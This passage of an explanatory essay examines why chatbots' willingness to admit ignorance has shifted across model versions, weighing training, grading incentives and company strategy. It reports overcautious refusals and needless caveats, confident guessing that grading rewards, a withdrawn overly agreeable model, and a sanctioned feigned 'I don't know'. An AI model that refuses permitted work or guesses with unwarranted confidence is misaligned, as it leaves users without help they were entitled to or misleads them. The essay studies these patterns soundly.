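Large swings in the guess rate must have another cause. The rise from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in Li's test of obscure facts is far too large to be a side effect of partial knowledge. From Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the guess rate fell sharply while knowledge increased only slightly. Better self-knowledge could have contributed to this drop, but no study has measured it in both models.

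Knowledge also doesn't explain why GPT-4 stopped giving opinions on most poll questions between March and June 2023, since those questions had no correct answer to learn. The link between diagnostic accuracy and missing medical disclaimers is weak evidence for the capability argument, because both changed as newer models came out.

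## Explanation by training: what raters, reward models and graders reward

Greater knowledge can't explain the large swings in how often chatbots guess, but training might. One of OpenAI's first attempts to train a model to please people produced one that hedged too much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists excessive hedging among the faults of that model, InstructGPT, a close relative of the first ChatGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that this was difficult to predict because it depended on so many factors. The usual account predicts the opposite effect, since people prefer confident answers and chatbots trained to please them should learn to sound confident. The researchers suspected that they had partly caused the hedging by telling raters to reward epistemic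 humility.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI also blamed training on example answers written by people, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the writer knows. For example, if a writer supplies an obscure birthday that the model has never seen, the model learns to make up dates. It can also learn to withhold a date it has seen if the writer answers "I don't know".

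### How raters' tastes reach the chatbot

In preference tuning, as described earlier, a reward model learns to predict raters' choices, and the chatbot is then trained to earn high scores from it. The usual formula turns the difference between two replies' scores into a predicted preference:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that raters will choose A 88% of the time.

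Raters choose between answers without giving a reason. Suppose they see two answers about the capital of Mauritania and choose "It's Nouakchott" over "I think it's Nouakchott". Both answers are right, so the reward model can learn only that raters disliked the hedge. It may then also give wrong answers a lower score for including "I think", even though the hedge would have helped the reader there.

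Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. (Kaitlyn Zhou's team is not the one that measured avoidance from GPT-3 to GPT-4.) They gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply but no answer, so accuracy couldn't affect the score. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

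The team also examined the preference data used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones.

The reward model seems to have exaggerated raters' preference for plain replies. If its scores convert to preferences by the usual formula, the gap between 4.03 and −1.86 implies that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. In the data, they chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the reward model was scoring fragments of replies, which were probably rare in its training data.

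Raters may also have had good reason to reject some of the hedged texts. When the researchers asked nine chatbots to show how sure they were, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject hedged answers more often. But accuracy can't explain the reward model's scores for openings that contained no answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer.

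A comparison of three GPT-3 models suggests that the change happens during preference tuning. When asked to express their certainty, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, which was trained on example answers, used more hedges than emphatic phrases. But text-davinci-003, which had also gone through preference tuning, used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2 models shifted in the same direction between their untuned and tuned versions.

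Ordinary users read plain statements much as the raters did. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of a chatbot's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. So a chatbot that stops hedging sounds certain to users even if it never says it is certain.

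### Confidence before and after each stage of training

The best-known measurement of tuning's effect on confidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which compared the probability GPT-4 gave its chosen answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its replies, and 7.4 points after it.

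Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the two charts, explain that the untuned model was so well calibrated because training a model to predict text penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low. Reinforcement learning doesn't include that penalty.

Losing this kind of calibration isn't always a fault. A model that gives each possible birthday the probability its training data support will sometimes produce a wrong date. It would make fewer errors if it answered "I don't know" instead, even though that answer departs from those probabilities.

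The damage may also be easy to undo. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that models looked badly calibrated after preference tuning until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single setting that sharpens or spreads out all of a model's probabilities. Tuning had made the probabilities too extreme, but they still carried information about which answers were likely to be right.

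More recent studies separate the stages of tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage, on 22,267 trivia questions. It counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's results.

| Stage just completed | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
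|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference tuning | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confidence rose at every stage, for both right and wrong answers, and it became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. The direction of these changes is more certain than the exact figures, because the first row is based on a count of 63 confident errors, while another table in the paper gives 38 for the same starting model.

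Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to Tülu 3's preference-tuning method, which skips the reward model and directly widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies. Widening the gap always improves the training score a little more, so the method has no built-in limit on the model's confidence.

To test this, they capped the gap while tuning a Mistral model. After eight passes through the training data, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors and the uncapped one 2,409. After a single pass, the numbers were 1,591 and 1,630. Leaving the gap uncapped therefore matters a great deal in prolonged training but has little effect in a single pass.

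*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar rise in confidence in four families of small open models, including Tülu 3. Preference tuning increased their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points but barely changed their accuracy. As in the Anthropic study, adjusting the temperature removed nearly all of this increase.

But after preference tuning, all four families scored better on a different test, in which the prompt included the penalty for a wrong answer and the models could decline. These models had become more confident internally without becoming worse at deciding when to answer. Internal probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for counting how often a chatbot admits ignorance.

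Two experiments isolated the effect of the training method by training copies of one model in different ways on the same material. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the copy trained on example answers ended with an average gap of 3.4 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 13.5 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so later training on examples can repair calibration. But in Tülu 3, training on examples came first and increased the number of confident errors, so the method alone doesn't determine the result.

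Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the answer also depends on when researchers measure confidence. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, the second received rewards for correct final answers, and the third had the stronger model correct its own attempts word by word.

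The researchers measured each model's confidence before it began to reason, then checked whether it was higher for problems the model went on to solve than for those it failed. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not predict success. The original model scored 0.59 and the copy trained on worked solutions 0.53. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.32, so it tended to be more confident about problems it went on to fail. The corrected copy scored 0.64.

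The ranking changed once the models had finished reasoning. The researchers had each model attempt every problem many times and took the most common answer. When they counted only the most confident tenth of attempts, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but fell by about five points for each of the others. In mathematics, at least, reinforcement learning does not simply ruin a model's ability to judge its own reliability.

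### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Besides using raters, companies compare models on standard tests, which Kalai and colleagues argue reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so a model never improves its expected score by declining to answer, however unsure it is.

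The researchers reviewed ten widely used tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, in which a grader rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. But "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with invented details could score a 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. The earlier formula for when a model should answer, turned around, gives the penalty for any chosen threshold *t*:

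penalty = *t* / (1 − *t*)

If *t* is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline, which scores zero. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%. A penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, gives a threshold of 50%.

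*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, tests whether ordinary grading would discourage a company from fixing the problem. The researchers gave four models a simple safeguard: each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

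| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but every model also lost some right ones. A company that looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if it subtracted one point for each wrong answer.

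A rerun of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows how ranking models by accuracy can favour the one that guesses. Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5 mini got 16.0%, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer 63.2% of them. When the researchers told both models never to decline, GPT-5 mini scored higher, with 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

GPT-5 mini's abstentions had also mostly prevented wrong answers. Forcing it to guess added 61.7 answers per 100 questions, and only 5.8 of those were right.

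This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it drove any particular release. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, but they don't report how OpenAI's training rewards admitting ignorance. Test scores evidently don't settle every decision, since OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it was less accurate on this test than o4-mini.

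Training can also use right-or-wrong grading directly. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program rewards the model only for correct solutions. A guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does, so the training strengthens whatever led to the lucky guess. Tülu 3's training ended with this kind of reinforcement learning, and its confident errors peaked at that stage.

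### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

If grading is the problem, telling a model how it will be graded should change its behaviour. In the 2026 experiments, the four large models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. With a one-point penalty, all four scored higher when they were told the rule. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

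But they still weren't cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions under ordinary instructions. When the researchers told it never to decline, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Unless the extra right answers were mostly lucky guesses, the model had been declining some questions it could answer.

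Moon found that small open models followed the rule much less closely. Moon tested twelve models, three successive training stages from each of four families, using Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share declined by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the mention of abstaining and not to the threshold.

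Poor self-knowledge alone doesn't explain this. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its own answer was right, so that it only had to compare two numbers. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly. Two larger models did much better on this test, but their decisions about ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

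Moon then tried to teach the rule to OLMo 3, one of the four open models, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17%, down from 31%). A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. Without that instruction, they had declined nearly all of them.

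Simply telling a model to admit ignorance can also fail. Huang and colleagues told the tuned version of Llama 3 8B to say that it didn't know unless it was completely confident. It withheld only 5.6% of its confident wrong answers, but about a third of its confident right ones.

A model may therefore decline often on a test with a stated rule without weighing the chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them, so in everyday use the chatbot applies whatever threshold it learned in training.

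### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

Companies teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so reasoning models might be expected to admit ignorance less often. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AbstentionBench*, the test with unanswerable questions that OpenAI later used on GPT-5. They found that extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

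The result fits the incentive, because training only on solvable problems never rewards a model for pointing out that a problem can't be solved, and often rewards it for continuing to try. The result also fits the misleading early confidence that Li and colleagues found in their copy trained by reinforcement learning.

Newer evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes chatbots less willing to decline to answer. GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI had trained on tasks with missing inputs, abstained more often on AbstentionBench than o3, another reasoning model. In Li's test of obscure facts, turning reasoning on made Gemini 2.5 Flash guess far more and Grok 4.20 far less. Li's test switches reasoning on and off within a finished model, whereas AbstentionBench compares models before and after reasoning training, so the two measure somewhat different things. Together, the results suggest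 that the effect of reasoning depends on what else the company rewards.

Abstention in reasoning models is also difficult to measure, because different methods can give very different rates for the same replies. Moon measured one model's abstention rate at 20% with a grader that judged the content of each reply, but at 1% with a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know".

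### The same methods can teach a model to decline

What raters and graders reward explains why GPT-4 almost stopped avoiding questions and why o4-mini guesses. It explains less well why other chatbots moved the other way. GPT-5 mini declined more than half of SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half the requests for a reference, and Google's leading models went from guessing most of the time to guessing very little. Nobody has suggested that their makers stopped using preference tuning or reinforcement learning. If the same methods can make a chatbot either more or less willing to admit ignorance, naming them doesn't explain either change.

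Open models show the same pattern under controlled conditions. The final versions of Moon's four model families all went through training on examples, preference tuning and further training. Given the same questions and a threshold of 75%, OLMo 3 declined to answer 70% of them, SmolLM3 10%, OLMo 2 6% and Tülu 3 4%. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 differed this much despite coming from the same developer.

Changing the reward can greatly change when a model declines to answer. In earlier work that Moon summarises, Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models, each with its own fixed penalty for wrong answers. The models trained with high penalties were better at choosing when to answer than a cut-off applied from outside. Che and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a reward for declining can produce a model that declines every question. OpenAI warned of a milder form of this failure when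 it launched ChatGPT.

Training therefore moves a chatbot's behaviour toward whatever is rewarded, and someone has to choose the reward. OpenAI's public rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify how much better each is than the next. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a wrong answer could lose 0.1 points or 9 points and the ranking would be the same. To get the best expected score, a model should answer when it is at least 9% sure under the first penalty, but only when it is at least 90% sure under the second.

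To test this explanation on commercial chatbots, researchers would need the rater instructions and scoring rules used for each version. InstructGPT is unusual because its developers disclosed the relevant instruction and connected it to the behaviour that followed. For most later versions, researchers can see that the guess rate changed but not what the company rewarded.

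## Explanation by product strategy: what companies said they changed

Companies seldom publish what their training rewards, but their release notes, launch posts and published rules of behaviour are evidence of what they meant to change. Only a test can show whether a chatbot then changed in that way.

Updates can have effects that a company did not intend, even when it is watching closely. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Four days later it withdrew the update because the model had become too agreeable. In January 2026, OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning because users seemed to prefer faster replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), this also accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which the company restored in February. Neither change was aimed at admissions of ignorance.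 But Li found that turning reasoning on or off can greatly alter how often a model guesses, so a company could change that behaviour while trying only to make replies faster.

### Launch claims and outside tests

The table compares what companies announced with what outsiders measured. The Claude 2.1 claim comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), and the Claude 3 claim from the company's announcement, which AIwire (2024) reprinted. OpenAI introduced two "Instant" models, the fast versions behind most ChatGPT conversations, in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). The hallucination figure for GPT-5.5 Instant is from iClarified's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT With Improved Accuracy and Memory Controls* (2026). The Claude Fable 5.1 claim is from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the October 2026 note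 is from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a page that reposts OpenAI's notes. The other claims come from OpenAI's notes and system cards. A dash means none of the outside tests described earlier can check the claim.

| Date | Version | What the company said | What outsiders measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Half as many false statements as Claude 2.0, and more declining | – |
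| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Fewer unnecessary refusals | – |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o update | Users tend to prefer it | Disclaimers on mammograms fell from 11.7% to 1.7% between the May and August API versions |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fewer hallucinations, more honesty about impossible tasks | Partly agrees: declined 5.4% of SimpleQA Verified, against 0.7% for o3 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals and caveats, fewer hallucinations | No test of caveats; Li's guess rate rose from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 43% for GPT-5.3 |
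| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts | No direct test; Li's guess rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.4 to 91% for GPT-5.5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards interrupt 85% fewer medical or biology questions | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals of harmless requests, more admissions that a search tool was missing | Broadly agrees on ignorance: guess rate of at most about 60% in AA-Omniscience, against 86% for GPT-5.5 |
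| October 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT | More concise and less flattering | – |

Claude 2.1 is the clearest case of a company saying it had made a chatbot more willing to admit ignorance. Anthropic based the claim on a test of 150 open-ended factual questions on varied topics, which it describes in the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*. Graders distinguished wrong answers, such as naming Montero as Bolivia's fifth most populous city, from replies that the model wasn't sure. Anthropic also says that Claude 2.1 was not a new base model, meaning that its initial training was not redone. The model therefore probably declined more questions because of later tuning, not because its knowledge had changed.

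The questions favored caution, however, because Anthropic had chosen many that it didn't expect a model to answer from memory, and declining those is nearly always right. To rule out that the new model was too cautious, Anthropic would have needed to report how often Claude 2.1 declined questions that Claude 2.0 had answered correctly.

Less than four months later, Anthropic announced that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and that Claude 3 would do so less. These were policy refusals of prompts close to the limits of what Claude was allowed to discuss, where Anthropic thought older models had misread harmless requests. The announcement therefore didn't reverse the Claude 2.1 change.

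When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2024, it wrote that experiments and feedback showed users tended to prefer the new version, but that it couldn't explain exactly how the replies differed. Sharma and colleagues later found far fewer disclaimers on mammograms in the August API version than in the May one. The API version and the ChatGPT update may not have been the same model, so the drop can't be attributed to the update. But OpenAI's release notes included nothing about a change in disclaimers for either version.

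OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said would give useful answers without unnecessary caveats. Users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could safely answer and sounded preachy. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply began with an explanation that it wouldn't help anyone hit a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant's began with the formula, followed by a request for details about the bow.

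Both replies warned that the simple formula ignores air resistance. GPT-5.3 Instant calculated a range of about 845 metres without drag, then put the realistic maximum at 200 to 350 metres. It dropped the preamble about policy but kept the caveat that affected the answer. This is consistent with removing only useless caution, though OpenAI picked the example.

In another example from the same post, GPT-5.2 Instant was asked for the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason. It named a deal from the previous winter and expressed no doubt about it. OpenAI called this reply stale and preferred GPT-5.3 Instant's, which named a more recent deal and introduced it as "the clear answer". The newer reply was better because it was more up to date, but OpenAI did not judge the replies on whether they acknowledged that their information might be out of date.

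OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated less in the company's own tests. On high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, the rate fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without. In conversations where users had flagged a factual error, it fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. Because a model had already made a mistake in each of those conversations, a new model could do better on them merely by making different mistakes. As with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI does not report separately how often the model declined to answer.

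The same problem affects the larger improvement OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.5 Instant. The company also advertised "tighter answers", and a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be false. If an answer shrinks from 20 claims, two of them false, to 10 claims with one false, the number of false claims halves while the error rate remains 10%. If OpenAI counted false claims instead of measuring their share, its figure could partly reflect shorter answers.

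It is also compatible with the high guess rates that outsiders measured, since GPT-5.5 had a higher guess rate than GPT-5 in AA-Omniscience but gave fewer wrong answers. Another reason not to treat those tests as a direct check on the launch claims is that they used API models, which may behave differently from the Instant versions in ChatGPT.

The figure for Fable 5.1 concerns only policy. Anthropic's safeguards give some requests a more restricted kind of reply, and the company said this would happen less often.

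OpenAI says little about either kind of caution in its newest notes. In November 2026 it promoted GPT-6.2 Astra for coding and complex professional work, and said the model used fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The first edition, from May 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In OpenAI's 2025 summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe humility as one of the company's core values and abstaining as part of it. They cite the Model Spec for the principle that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

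The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, made "Do not lie" a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" a guideline, the lowest rank. A model may set aside a user-level rule only if someone explicitly tells it to, but it may set aside a guideline based on context alone. It could therefore omit a caveat when the user obviously wants a one-word answer.

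OpenAI's announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* emphasised people's freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". In the October 2025 edition of the spec, OpenAI (2025) put this into practice by telling models never to avoid a subject only because it is controversial, and warned against "excessive qualifications" where an answer is clear. For instance, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes instead of calling the question complex.

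In the same edition, OpenAI told models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty when necessary. Its stated aim was therefore both less evasion and more honesty about ignorance. OpenAI still allowed a model to reply that it had no opinion on affirmative action, provided it offered to explain the different views. This resembles the answer GPT-4 had begun giving to opinion polls in June 2023.

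One example in the October edition allows a chatbot to feign ignorance. A developer who has built a product on GPT-4 wants to keep that secret and tells the chatbot to say it doesn't know which model it uses. When a user asks, OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Because the developer's instruction is explicit, it overrides the rule against lying. An admission of ignorance can therefore be a policy refusal, and a study that sorts replies by their stated reasons would misclassify it.

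In September 2025, OpenAI replaced the Model Spec's refusal style with "safe completion", in which a model gives whatever help it safely can instead of just declining. This makes refusals harder to count, because a reply that withholds the dangerous part of an answer may look like an ordinary answer. In December, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager seems to be at risk, the model should make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. OpenAI added this disclaimer while trying to remove unnecessary caveats elsewhere.

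In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises. In October it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. The 2023 version included a principle favouring replies that gave the least impression of medical authority. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model. Like OpenAI, Anthropic came to distinguish needless caveats from honest uncertainty.

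Rules like these don't show how a chatbot actually behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec partly a target for the company's models and explicitly denies claiming that they already meet it perfectly. OpenAI had told its models to express uncertainty since May 2024, yet o3, released in April 2025, attempted almost every SimpleQA question. No change in the published rules matched the later swings in Li's guess rates for the full-size GPT models either, so those swings didn't come from a public decision to stop expressing uncertainty.

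### The case that competition reduces caution

The argument that companies made chatbots less humble for commercial reasons has four steps:

1. Users and reviewers dislike caution that gets in their way.
2. Companies compete for users, so they favour versions that users like.
3. Companies therefore remove caution.
4. Some of what they remove is honest admission of ignorance.

OpenAI's description of user feedback on GPT-5.2 Instant is good evidence that users dislike some forms of caution. But one long-time user complained that ChatGPT had become less agreeable. *I'm tired of having to turn every message into a prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a gradual change from GPT-5.3 onwards, when the chatbot began to reply more often that "we can't conclude that". The user objected less to being challenged than to being corrected before the chatbot had understood what they were trying to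 do. This is one person's recollection, and they had asked the chatbot itself to explain the change, but it suggests that users can notice fewer caveats of one sort and more of another in the same product.

OpenAI's own notes support the claim that user preferences influence releases. The company cited those preferences when it updated GPT-4o in August 2024 and when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. It also wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback. OpenAI doesn't always follow short-term preferences; it withdrew the agreeable version of GPT-4o, for example. Still, it has often said that it changes its models to make conversation more pleasant.

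OpenAI removed some caution deliberately. In the same notes, it said that GPT-5.3 Instant would refuse less and use fewer caveats. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) adds that the model's safety measures were largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant. This suggests that the company was mainly changing how the model applied existing limits, rather than declaring more subjects safe.

The evidence is weakest for the final step, the claim that OpenAI set out to remove honest admissions of ignorance. Its examples of needless caution were preambles about safety, moralising and unwanted emotional reassurance, and none was an honest "I don't know". Showing that intent would require a company statement or internal record, and the launch posts contain neither.

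Outsiders have speculated about what companies left unexplained. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study of medical disclaimers by Sharma and colleagues, suggests that companies may be dropping the warnings to win trust as they compete for users. Without the warnings, he thinks, people will worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. This plausibly describes what a company could gain, but he offers no evidence about how any company made the decision.

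Commercial pressure can also lead a company to make its chatbot admit ignorance more often. Anthropic told businesses that fewer false statements would let them use Claude 2.1 with greater trust, and that customers had asked for more accurate work on long documents. A law firm may prefer no answer to an invented one, even if a casual user would find that annoying. Competition for users doesn't by itself predict whether a company will reward guessing or declining. Google competes with OpenAI for many of the same users, yet its leading models declined to answer far more often than OpenAI's in 2026.

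### Removing useless caution or useful caution

A more favourable reading of the same announcements is that companies were removing uninformative warnings while teaching models to admit ignorance where it mattered. The loss of general medical disclaimers is consistent with this reading.

This reading fits what the companies said they intended better than the argument from competition does. Anthropic promised more admissions of uncertainty in Claude 2.1 and fewer needless refusals in Claude 3. OpenAI reported both changes at once for GPT-6 Astra, and the fall in the model's guess rate on AA-Omniscience gives that report some outside support. Both companies also distinguish between admitting uncertainty and refusing needlessly in their published rules.

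The product-strategy explanation fits OpenAI's models from late 2025 to spring 2026 less well. Over those months the company said it was cutting caveats and improving accuracy, and Li's guess rate rose with every full-size version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had been adding useful admissions of ignorance to those models, the rate should have fallen or at least stayed level. Guess rates don't show whether the rise was a side effect of training for directness, a result of changes unrelated to tone, or something the company accepted because users liked the product.

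A better test would give each version two sets of questions, one that it can reliably answer and one that it can't. Researchers would have to use separate runs that require an answer to find out which questions belong in each set. Suppose an old version adds a needless caveat to 40 of 100 answers in the first set and admits ignorance on 30 of 100 questions in the second. If the new version's figures are 10 and 30, the company has removed only needless caution, but if they are 10 and 8, it has removed useful caution too.

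Even a clear result would show what had changed but not why. Evidence of motive would have to come from inside the companies, especially from the user trials in which they compare candidate versions before release. If a company chose between two equally knowledgeable versions, the argument from competition would be right about that release if the company picked the one that guessed more because testers preferred it, and wrong if it picked the one that admitted ignorance more often despite lower ratings.

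On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on its Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. This allowed a partial test of whether a change that OpenAI described purely as one of style also reduced admissions of ignorance. Researchers with both kinds of account could have asked the same questions before and after that date. If admissions had fallen only on the cheaper plans, that would have been evidence that the style change reduced them.
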